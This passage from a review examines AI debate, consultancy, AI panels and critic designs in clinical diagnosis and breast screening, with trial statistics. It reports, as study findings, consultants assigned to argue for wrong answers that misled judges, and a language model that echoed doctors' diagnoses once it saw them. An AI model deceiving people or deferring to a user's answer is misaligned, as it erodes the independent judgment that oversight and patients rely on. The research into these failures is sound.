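Sincere dissent can also carry weight because the dissenter takes a risk. A junior who contradicts three seniors and risks a bonus must take the objection seriously. The relay removed that risk, along with any sign that a person was behind the objection. The junior's sincere opinion looked like one of the AI's routine remarks, and some of the seniors treated it that way. They might have ignored the junior anyway, since they usually got their way without the AI too. To separate these explanations, researchers could show groups the same objection and vary only whether they attribute it to a colleague,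 to an AI told to disagree, or to an AI that reached its own conclusion.

### Two AIs on opposite sides

In the designs so far, one AI works with a group. In debate, two AIs argue for different answers and one person judges. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose knowledge exceeds their own. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than the truth against a capable opponent. Like an analyser, a debate gives the judge a case for each option and no overall recommendation. But each debater argues to win, so the judge can't rely on either one to mention the weaknesses of its own case.

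Researchers usually compare debate with **consultancy**, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The experimenters choose the adviser's side at random, so the adviser argues for the wrong answer about half the time. This makes it much less reliable than a recommender that a hospital would buy.

In the early experiments, the judge answered difficult questions about a text that only the debaters could read and quote from. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Julian Michael and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, and judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 60% with no help.

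These results depend heavily on the text being hidden from the judge. A judge who has not read a story knows very little about it, so any quotation is useful, and some of the benefit of debate comes from getting evidence to the judge. An honest debater can also quote the passage that a dishonest opponent left out, whereas nobody corrects a dishonest consultant. A judge who could read the whole text would need both kinds of help much less. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges in 2024 on questions without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judges answer directly. A patient who can't read an X-ray is in roughly the same position as the judges in the early experiments. A radiologist can read the image, so would probably gain less from hearing two AIs argue about it.

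### Debates about disputed claims

Judges may also start with strong opinions, which few people have about an unfamiliar story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as that cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. Either two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim or one copy acted as a consultant. The researchers gave the AIs reference sources to cite in both cases.

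Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after. Debate improved accuracy by the same 7 points for people with mainstream views and for sceptics, although Rahman and colleagues conclude that it helps people with mainstream views most. The final gap between debate and consultancy was 15 points for people with mainstream views but only 5 for sceptics, which could be chance. The gaps differ because consultancy made people with mainstream views less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

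Their results for consultancy show how easily a single adviser can mislead people:

| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 135 | 90% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 49% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 75% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 90 | 19% |

Half of the judges who started with the right answer gave it up when the consultant argued against it. Across all sessions, judges ended up right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If these rates held with a more reliable consultant, judges would match the 70% accuracy of debate once the consultant was right about 70% of the time, and would reach about 79% if it was right 90% of the time. They might do even better, because people tend to follow an adviser more readily when they know it is reliable.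 Debate therefore protects people against an adviser that is often wrong or dishonest, but Rahman and colleagues do not show that it beats a good recommender.

In the newest experiments with human judges, the debaters no longer have special access to evidence. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argue about obscure topics in science and technology. Its only advantage was greater general knowledge, since it had no hidden text or answer key. The 507 participants included roughly equal numbers who began with true beliefs about their topic and with false ones, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

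Each judge chose between two statements before and after reading a single debate. Debate raised accuracy significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. This is encouraging, but the debate judges started below 50%, so guessing at random after the debate would have produced about half of their improvement. Their final score corresponds to 53 correct answers from 92 judges, which is not clearly better than guessing. The percentages also imply about 80 judges for consultancy, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the final nine-point gap between debate and consultancy.

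Carro and colleagues also combined judges into small groups. With a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. Individual judges from the same pool were right about 61% of the time after a debate, so voting added little. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before people talked and 62% afterwards.

A judge's confidence was more useful. When judges rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, they were right 75% of the time. Only 28% of judgments reached that level, so an organisation that accepted them would still need another way to settle most cases.

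### Advice from a panel

People can now put the same question to several AIs, which usually answer without debating each other. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested panels of one, three and five AIs on 260 people in Japan. Participants made 50 predictions about people's incomes, criminal reoffending or interest in a second date. They gave an initial answer, saw each AI's prediction and reasons, and then gave a final answer. The AIs were simple statistical models, each right on exactly 70% of the cases, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations. People alone were right 64% of the time.

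People made more accurate decisions with three AIs than with one on two of the three tasks. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 74% for income and from 64% to 68% for dating, but did not change significantly for reoffending. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. If the AIs' errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But all the models were trained on the same 500 examples, so they probably shared many mistakes, and people did not always follow the majority.

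They followed it much more often when it was unanimous. For panels of three, the table shows how often people gave up their first answer when the majority contradicted it:

| Task | Panel | Switched when the majority was right | Switched when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 79% |
| Income | One AI dissented | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 58% |
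| Reoffending | One AI dissented | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 68% |
| Dating | One AI dissented | 37% | 35% |

Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing minority views because a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. But dissent also led people to reject more of the majority's good advice. In signal detection terms, it changed their bias but did little to improve their discrimination, the ability to tell good advice from bad. Following a unanimous panel was often sensible anyway, because the AIs were right more often when they all agreed.

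When people received advice from a panel of five AIs, their accuracy improved if four AIs agreed and one dissented. If the panel split three to two, their accuracy did not improve and their confidence fell. For another 88 participants, the researchers gave the AIs human faces, names and a chatty style, which made no significant difference to accuracy or to how often people followed the AIs' advice.

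Some participants said they treated the majority as evidence, while others felt pushed to go along with it. Treating it as evidence is reasonable only if the AIs are at least partly independent. Five copies of the same model would often agree, and their agreement would tell people little more than a single answer, but people might find it as persuasive as agreement among five separate systems.

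## Experiments with clinicians on diagnosis

Most of the participants so far were amateurs, but researchers were already testing critics on medical staff in the 1990s, in hospital blood banks.

### A critic in the blood bank

Some patients carry antibodies that would attack a donor's red blood cells. To identify these antibodies, a medical technologist mixes the patient's serum with a panel of red cells that have known surface markers, and works out which antibodies could have caused the pattern of reactions. This is a long process of elimination, so an early mistake can make the final answer wrong.

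AIDA, one of the critics from that period, monitored technologists' reasoning for errors and displayed feedback as they worked. If a technologist crossed off an antibody that the reactions had not ruled out, for example, the software could flag that step before the technologist reached a wrong diagnosis. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, argue that people can also judge the criticism more easily this way, because doing the task themselves gives them a basis for assessing the computer's reasoning.

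The team compared two groups of technologists on four cases. The group that used the critic misdiagnosed significantly fewer cases than the group with no decision support (p < 0.000005). According to the team's 1999 report, the critic eliminated misdiagnosis in three of the four cases. The test included a case that AIDA's knowledge did not fully cover. Technologists with the critic seemed to do better on that case too, but the improvement was only a trend.

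That case is the most interesting of the four. Where the software's knowledge is complete, a recommender might also have eliminated the mistakes by stating the answer. A critic is more useful if people can also do well with it when its knowledge is incomplete, but the evidence for this is the weakest part of the result.

A pilot study with 32 certified technologists compared the critic with a collaborative design, in which the computer completed parts of the analysis on request. The collaborative design led to 29% more errors than the critic, according to *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020), an older paper that its journal put online that year.

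This is one of the few direct comparisons of the two kinds of design with professionals, and the critic performed better. However, the collaborative version took over subtasks and did not recommend a diagnosis, so the result doesn't show that a critic works better than a system that recommends one. Identifying antibodies also involves many separate steps that software can check, whereas a radiologist who judges at a glance that a shadow is a tumour leaves a critic much less to check.

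### Seventy doctors and a language model

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model should give its opinion before or after the doctor. Seventy American physicians, 39 of them still in training, had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. In the AI-first group, 27 doctors could use the model from the start. In the human-first group, 43 doctors answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites, then gave the model their answers and could revise them.

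The model, a version of GPT-4 with special instructions, offered five possible diagnoses and seven next steps. It could then produce a table that compared its diagnoses with the doctor's and briefly criticised each one, and the doctor could discuss any of this with it. Both versions therefore combined a recommender with a critic, so the trial can't separate their effects.

| | Average score | Gain over conventional resources (95% interval) |
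|---|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% | |
| Doctors with AI, human-first | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| Doctors with AI, AI-first | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |
| AI alone | 87% | |

Graders marked each case out of 19, so these scores are not percentages of correct diagnoses. Fifteen marks were for naming plausible diagnoses and listing the evidence for and against them. The other four were for the final diagnosis and the next steps, which the researchers call clinically actionable decisions. The AI-first group scored three percentage points higher overall than the human-first group, but this could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a difference much below ten. On actionable decisions, the AI-first group led by 8.9 percentage points, with an interval from 1.1 to 16.

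The 75% baseline comes from the human-first group's original answers, so the rise to 82% includes any gain these doctors would have made from a second look without AI. No group took a second look without AI, so the size of that gain is unknown. The AI-first result doesn't have this problem, but it compares different doctors.

In the human-first group, scores on actionable decisions rose in 52 of 146 cases after doctors consulted the AI, and fell in 12 (8%). Eleven of the 12 falls were by one point out of four. In total, doctors gained 102 points and lost 13. The researchers do not report whether the AI's advice was wrong in those 12 cases, so the 8% does not measure over-reliance.

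The paper lists the AI's score when working alone as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. The 90% is probably the median, 89.5%, rounded up, while the 87% is the average. The doctors' scores are also averages, so 87% is the fairer comparison. By either figure, the doctors with AI did no better than the AI alone.

Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to their special instructions, because an earlier trial with the same cases and an ordinary version of GPT-4 had found no significant benefit. But only 8% of the doctors in the new trial had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier one, and this could also explain the improvement. The new trial had no group using the ordinary version, which would have helped show whether the instructions made the difference.

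### An AI that repeats the doctor's diagnoses

The human-first doctors in this trial answered before using the AI, which is supposed to protect them from its influence. They then pasted the case and their answers into the chat together, which exposed the AI to their influence. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering their answers.

To check whether the doctor's answers influenced the model's, Everett and colleagues sampled 29 cases from each group, all about the same two patients. They compared the model's lists in both groups with the diagnoses that human-first doctors had given. The model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen the doctor's answers, and in 3% when it hadn't. It also repeated all of the doctor's next steps more often, in 52% of cases against 24%.

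The sample is small, and the researchers decided on this check only after noticing the pattern in the transcripts. The model could also list five diagnoses, so it had room to repeat the doctor's three and add two of its own. Even so, the contrast of about 14 cases against one is unlikely to be due to chance.

Copying like this would do more damage to a critic than to an ordinary recommender, because a selective critic is useful only if its assessment is independent of the doctor's. In the earlier example of 400 cases, the critic objected 130 times, and when it stayed silent the doctor was right 94% of the time. Suppose the AI instead saw the doctor's answer and went along with it in half of those 130 disputes. It would miss half of the mistakes it could have caught. Its silence would also be a much weaker sign that the doctor was right, because the doctor would be right in only 83% of the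 silent cases, compared with 75% of all cases.

A better instruction may not fix this, since the model already had a clear one. A safer method is to run the model on the case alone, save its analysis, and only then show it the doctor's answer. A design in which the doctor answers first doesn't require showing that answer to the AI.

In 10% of the human-first cases, the model left out the table that was supposed to compare and criticise the diagnoses. Older critiquing systems such as AIDA ran on fixed rules, so they would not have left out their critiques at random.

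### Radiologists who rarely changed their minds

The doctors in that trial revised their answers fairly readily, but specialists reading images may not. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. The AI gave a probability for every finding and flagged those it rated at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw this output along with the image, and eight saw it only after recording their own diagnoses.

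The human-first radiologists changed just 70 of their 10,560 first answers, even though their answers conflicted with the AI's flags far more often than that. They reported 65% of the findings that the AI flagged, compared with 71% in the AI-first group. Answering first made them less likely to agree with the AI whether or not it was right. The table shows accuracy on the findings that radiologists are least likely to dispute:

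| | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

If these rates held elsewhere, the AI-first design would be more accurate unless the AI was wrong about more than a third of the findings. This threshold is rough because the differences in the table are small compared with their margins of error. The equivalent threshold from Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment was about one in five.

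Overall accuracy was 91% for the AI-first group, 90% for the human-first group and 94% for the AI alone. These figures make performance look better than it was, because only 7% of the possible findings were present. A radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93%, more than either group. The share of real findings missed is more informative, and it was also nearly the same in the two groups, at 16% for AI-first and 17% for human-first.

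For findings that needed urgent care, the order made little difference. The AI-first group reported 67% of those the AI flagged, and the human-first group reported 65%. For less serious findings, the AI-first group reported 76% and the human-first group 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into the diagnoses that mattered most. A hospital could therefore worry less about AI-first software for urgent findings than the overall results suggest, though the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data.

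The radiologists could also say they would ask a colleague for a second opinion. Both groups did so for about 1% of findings, but when radiologists reported something the AI had not flagged, the AI-first group did so 11% of the time and the human-first group 6%. For urgent findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. Some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, so these averages are uncertain.

This result counts against human-first designs, because a disagreement with a fairly accurate AI is a good reason to consult someone else, and the people who had already committed to an answer seemed less inclined to do so. They may have been more confident in their own diagnoses, or may have paid less attention to the AI. They also found its advice useful for only 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the AI-first group, although this difference could be due to chance. Both groups averaged about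 190 seconds per image, so answering first did not take extra time.

### The opposite pattern with rare diseases

In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) found that doctors who answered first ended up closer to the AI. Their system, PULSE, combines a language model with searches of the medical literature. They tested it on 82 published cases of rare hormonal and related diseases, which are much harder than the cases most doctors see.

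Alone, PULSE ranked the correct diagnosis first in 57% of cases, compared with 35% for junior specialists, 23% for residents (doctors still in training), and 66% for the one senior specialist. In a human-first design, five junior specialists reconsidered their diagnoses after reading PULSE's output. Another three junior specialists and three residents had its output from the start.

| | Correct diagnosis given first | Cases where doctor and AI were both right or both wrong |
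|---|---|---|
| Junior specialists, human-first | 48% to 56% | 85% to 94% |
| Junior specialists and residents, AI-first | 45% to 62% | 63% to 88% |

Each range runs from the lowest-scoring to the highest-scoring doctor. The human-first doctors mostly converged on PULSE, and none of them beat it. Some AI-first doctors beat it, but others scored well below it. The best of them, a resident, was right about 51 cases, four more than PULSE.

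The results may differ from those of the veterinary study partly because the doctors had more to gain from the AI's advice. The radiologists were reading familiar kinds of images and were nearly as accurate as their AI. The junior specialists had struggled with diseases that most of them had probably never seen, and then received a better answer with references, so they had little reason to defend their guesses. The form of the advice may matter too, because a written argument gives a doctor more to consider than a percentage beside the name of a finding.

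The groups were tiny, however, and Huang and colleagues did not report assigning doctors to the two designs at random. They also apparently compared the AI-first residents with other residents who had worked unaided, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The study shows that the reluctance of Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists doesn't extend to all clinicians, but it doesn't establish that answering first makes people follow an AI more.

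### When the language model is wrong

The five human-first specialists corrected between 35% and 47% of the diagnoses they had got wrong. They also abandoned some correct diagnoses because of PULSE's advice. Huang and colleagues describe such switches as rare, but they appear not to be, based on the paper's own figures.

The most experienced of the five specialists diagnosed 38 of the 82 cases correctly unaided. Even at the lowest correction rate in the group, this specialist would have corrected 16 of the other 44, for a total of 54. But nobody finished with more than 46, so this specialist must have given up at least eight correct diagnoses, or about one in five. All five still improved overall because they had started with many more wrong diagnoses than right ones. A senior specialist, who starts with more right answers, would have less to gain from revising diagnoses in the same way.

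PULSE tended to err towards rare or elaborate explanations. For example, it diagnosed the more severe form of an inherited cholesterol disorder without enough evidence to distinguish it from the common form. It also tended to suggest cancer when a patient had a mass or badly abnormal blood results, and could attribute high calcium to cancer when the cause was long immobility. Residents, by contrast, missed rare conditions such as Liddle syndrome, an inherited cause of high blood pressure, because they did not think of them.

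These differences are encouraging for the design of an AI critic. PULSE named 270 different diseases across the cases, while the senior specialist named 209. A critic with this wider range could suggest a rare disease, and the doctor could then check whether the evidence supports it. But a critic with PULSE's tendencies would suggest cancer far too often, and each suggestion could lead to another scan or biopsy. The critic would need to cite the evidence that distinguishes its suggestion from the doctor's diagnosis, and make no suggestion without such evidence.

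Everett and colleagues' trial includes a small example of a doctor criticizing the model. The model stated that a patient had a fever, although the recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. The doctor pointed this out and the model agreed. The doctor could catch the mistake by reading the notes carefully, without having a better explanation of the case.

### Hiding the AI from the doctor

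If doctors sometimes ignore good advice and sometimes abandon correct answers, a hospital could hide the AI's answer from them. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared hiding the AI's answer with showing it as ordinary advice in four specialties. In the hidden design, as in Berger and colleagues' hybrid confirmation tree, a second reader settles any disagreement between the AI and the first reader.

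The studies involved 14 radiologists reading knee MRI scans, 44 medical professionals reading electrocardiograms (ECGs, or recordings of the heart's electrical activity), 16 orthopaedic doctors looking for fractures of the spine on X-rays, and 256 specialists and trainees assessing endoscopy videos of the bowel. The table shows accuracy:

| | Knee MRI | ECG | Spine X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
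| People alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| AI-first advice | 84% | 82% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Human-first advice | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Hidden AI with a second reader | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

The hidden AI design did best in three of the four specialties, though its lead in X-ray reading was one point and could be chance. In two of the three, there was no AI-first advice to compare it with. The researchers simulated the hidden design by drawing pairs of readers at random from the recorded answers, rather than running it with live doctors. Its margins of error depend on the number of draws, so a longer simulation would narrow them even if no additional doctor read a scan. The narrow margins therefore make the lead look more certain than it is.

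ECG reading was the exception because people alone were right only 54% of the time, so asking a second reader to settle a dispute was little better than chance. The hidden design did worse than letting the AI decide every case. An experienced cardiologist might have done better as the second reader, since the accuracy of Berger and colleagues' tree also depended heavily on who broke the ties.

The success of AI-first advice in ECG reading is harder to explain. The AI was right 70% of the time, and people who saw its answer before giving their own scored 82%. Even if they accepted every correct answer, they must also have recognised at least 40% of the AI's mistakes. Yet the human-first group, working with an equally accurate AI, scored only 66%. The researchers assigned participants to the two groups at random, but the study used only 20 ECGs and 44 people, so the size of this gap needs confirming.

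The hidden design needs extra staff because each case on which the first reader and the AI disagree requires a second reader. They disagreed on 26% of the endoscopy cases, 32% of the MRI scans and 39% of the ECGs and X-rays. The first reader also never learned about the disagreement. This protects first readers from bad advice, but it keeps them from finding out what they missed, which may matter for their skills in the long run. A hospital could give them this feedback by showing them the result after the decision is final.

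Across all these studies, clinicians were no more accurate when they answered before seeing the AI's advice than when they saw it first. AI-first advice did better on knee MRI scans, on ECGs and in Everett and colleagues' actionable decisions, and the two orders did about equally well in the veterinary and rare-disease studies. The earlier arithmetic would predict this, because each of these AIs was more accurate than most of the people using it. Human-first advice did well in X-ray reading, where people and AI were about equally accurate alone, but that study had no AI-first group.

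### When the AI is far ahead

The gap between doctors and AI was modest in most of these experiments, but it is much wider in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which reports results for a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. In simulations of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system could ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis. It was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

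The system resembles a panel of doctors, with several AI agents that question the patient, order tests and discuss the diagnosis among themselves. The agents therefore do some of the work of a doctor's critic before any doctor is involved. According to Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a report for a Ukrainian news site, the panel improved on the underlying models, but much of the progress came from improvements in those models.

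According to the same report, specialists or teams would normally handle cases this difficult, but neither took part in the comparison. Their absence matters because Huang and colleagues' senior specialist outscored PULSE in endocrinology, although PULSE was a much smaller system and the difference could be due to chance. Access to books and search engines also affects the gap between doctors and AI. In a 2025 version of the Microsoft comparison, doctors who had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues scored 19.9%, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

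Still, the AI's advantage over generalists is large enough to change what each design can contribute. Suppose that a doctor and an AI with these success rates see 100 of the hard cases, that their errors are independent, and that they never make the same wrong diagnosis. Both are right in 30 cases, only the AI in 53, only the doctor in six, and neither in 11. They agree on the 30 cases they both get right and disagree on the other 70.

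| Arrangement | Correct diagnoses out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 36 |
| Hidden AI, with a similar doctor settling disagreements | 55 |
| AI alone, or a doctor who always follows it | 83 |
| Doctor who recognises every time which side is right | 89 |

The hidden design, which did best in three of Cabitza and colleagues' four studies, now does much worse than the AI alone because it leaves the final decision in 70 cases to someone who is right about a third of the time. A specialist would be a better second reader, and the best use of this design may be to decide which patients need a specialist based on the AI's disagreement.

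A recommender could bring the doctor up to 83, but only if the doctor accepts almost all of its recommendations. The doctor's own judgment could add at most six correct diagnoses, and probably fewer, because cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for doctors too. Asking the doctor to answer first may help keep the doctor in practice, but otherwise it would probably just make good advice easier to reject.

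A selective critic would object in all 70 disputed cases, and the doctor would be wrong in 64 of them. The objection would be a good warning but a poor way to reach the right diagnosis, because there are hundreds of possible diseases and the doctor would learn only that the first guess is probably wrong. If the AI knows the likely answer, withholding it to remain a critic could harm the patient. A devil's advocate has the same problem, and the doctor also couldn't tell from its objections which 64 diagnoses to doubt.

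An analyser can help more here, provided its options include the right disease. PULSE's first choice was correct in 57% of cases, but its list of four contained the correct diagnosis in 79%. In the 22% of cases where the correct diagnosis was on the list but not first, a doctor could improve on the AI by choosing it. An AI as accurate as MAI-DxO would leave less room for improvement, and the doctor would need to be good at telling a few strong candidates apart. The earlier experiment that showed people two possible answers suggests that many doctors would simply take the first.

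It may be more promising to reverse the adversarial design and have the AI make the diagnosis and the doctor test it. The doctor wouldn't need to be a better diagnostician than the AI to notice that it had reported a fever the patient didn't have, that the patient's story had changed, or that the patient couldn't tolerate the proposed treatment. Noticing these problems often depends on information the AI never receives. Simulated cases leave out most of this information, because someone has already examined the patient and written down what matters. None of the experiments above compared doctors who test an AI's diagnosis with doctors who make the diagnosis and receive advice.

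It is also unknown how much of the advantage would remain in a hospital. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients and that a hospital study is planned.

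## AI in screening programmes and clinics

Some of these designs are already used with patients. The largest studies come from breast screening, in which radiologists examine mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) from women without symptoms. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. If they suspect cancer, they recall the woman for further tests. About six in every 1,000 women screened turn out to have cancer, so radiologists spend most of their time confirming that nothing is wrong.

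### Deciding how many radiologists look

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In early 2026 it was still the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography with published results, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes software that gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The score was on the screen from the start, so this part of the design was AI-first. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists were to turn the marks on only at the end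 of their own reading, so this part was human-first. For the riskiest 1% of mammograms, radiologists were instructed to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

MASAI therefore tested a collaborative design in which the AI also determined how much human attention each woman received. The table combines these results with later follow-up from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result, before the next screening or within two years.

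| | AI-supported screening | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers with 44% fewer readings and raised only seven more false alarms. The trial can't show how much of this came from the risk score, the marks, the second reader for high scores or the instruction to recall, because the protocol for every woman in the AI group included all four.

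The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported screening led to many more interval cancers, and the researchers had set the limit at 20% more. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a 95% interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI-supported screening stayed within the limit. The 12% difference could easily be due to chance, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents it as a reduction due to AI.

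The rise in sensitivity should also be interpreted carefully. Two randomised groups of this size should develop about the same number of cancers, but over the whole period 420 were found in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer were found afterwards. The difference of 65 may reflect cancers that ordinary screening would have found at the next round, cancers that would never have harmed the woman, or, in part, chance. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all cancers found, so these extra cancers raise it in any of these cases. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, and some in situ cancers never do. If the AI group has fewer cancers at its next screening, most of the extra ones were probably just found earlier.

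The claim that AI saves work is better supported. The MASAI trial is good evidence that a programme can cut its readings by almost half without missing many more cancers.

### A warning after the radiologist has said no

The German PRAIM study is the largest test of a selective critic on patients. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 463,094 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose to use an AI viewer made by Vara. The study counted a woman in the AI group if at least one of her radiologists used the viewer.

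The viewer tagged 59% of the AI group's mammograms as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist, which is an AI-first recommendation. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% that the software rated highly suspicious. The radiologist first read each of these without help, and the viewer displayed a warning only if the radiologist called the mammogram normal. The warning marked the suspicious region and prompted a second look. The software made no recommendation for the remaining 39%.

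| Stage | Mammograms | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI group | 260,739 | |
| Software rated it highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Radiologist read it as normal and saw the warning | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted the warning | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 | 38% |

The 204 cancers made up 12% of all those found in the AI group. Finding them took about 2.7 recalls per cancer, compared with about seven in the AI group as a whole.

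The figure of 204 is best taken as an upper limit on how many extra cancers were found because of the warnings. Eisemann and colleagues write that the programme would otherwise have missed these cancers, which is probably too strong, because the other radiologist read the same mammogram separately and might have flagged some of them anyway. Radiologists who know that a warning will follow a mistake may also read less carefully, in which case the safety net would partly be correcting mistakes it had helped cause.

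Radiologists rejected or ignored 1,156 warnings, and nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues plan to check after two to three years of follow-up. Until then, the 48% acceptance rate could mean that radiologists were sensibly rejecting false alarms or that they were dismissing real tumours.

Radiologists could also overrule the software by suspecting cancer in a mammogram it had tagged "normal". This led to 1,905 recalls, which found 20 cancers, or about one for every 95 recalls. The comparison with the safety net is uneven because the "normal" tag covers the mammograms least likely to show cancer, while the warning covers those most likely to. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged "normal", the detection rate would have stayed almost the same and 15% fewer women would have been recalled than with ordinary double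 reading.

### What radiologists' choices did to the results

After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about equal, at 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group.

The adjustment matters a great deal here because radiologists could see the "normal" tags before choosing which viewer to use. Some read the tagged mammograms in the Vara viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. One practical reason was that the Vara viewer initially could not enlarge all four images at once. This switching moved mammograms with a higher risk of cancer into the control group, which would have raised that group's detection rate even if the AI had been useless.

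Eisemann and colleagues had to abandon their original plan of analysis. They instead gave most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given the radiologists involved and the software's tag. These are the figures before and after:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
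| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubled the gain in detection and removed a 16% increase in recalls. It may well be right, since the researchers chose the method by simulating the bias, and it correctly found almost no effect when they tested it on a sham intervention. But PRAIM's adjusted results depend on a model of why radiologists chose one viewer over another, whereas MASAI used random assignment. The counts of warnings and cancers don't depend on the adjustment, but they have no control group, so they can't show what would have happened without the warnings.

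More than half of the adjusted gain in PRAIM (0.6 of the 1.0 per 1,000) was in in situ cancers. The gain in invasive cancers, which matter more, was 0.4 per 1,000 and could be due to chance. In MASAI, the increase in invasive cancers detected, from 217 to 270, was significant.

### The simulation behind the safety net

The safety net came from an earlier simulation funded by Vara, *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022). Malone and colleagues cite it as a strategy similar to their adversarial design. The software handles the mammograms it classifies with high confidence and refers the rest to a radiologist. In records from two screening sites, this raised the average radiologist's sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0, while the software cleared 63% of the mammograms.

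The resemblance to adversarial design is weaker than it looks. Leibig and colleagues simulated partial automation. They assumed that radiologists would accept every confident judgment, which they acknowledge is the same as letting the software decide those cases alone. In practice, PRAIM's radiologists accepted fewer than half of the warnings they saw. The simulation also used only cancers that screening had already found, so it could not measure how well the safety net catches cancers that both radiologists miss, which is its main purpose.

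Malone and colleagues also want an adversarial AI to examine the person's reasons, but even in PRAIM the software had access only to the radiologist's verdict. Its warning amounted to a recommendation, as do those of other selective critics on yes-or-no questions.

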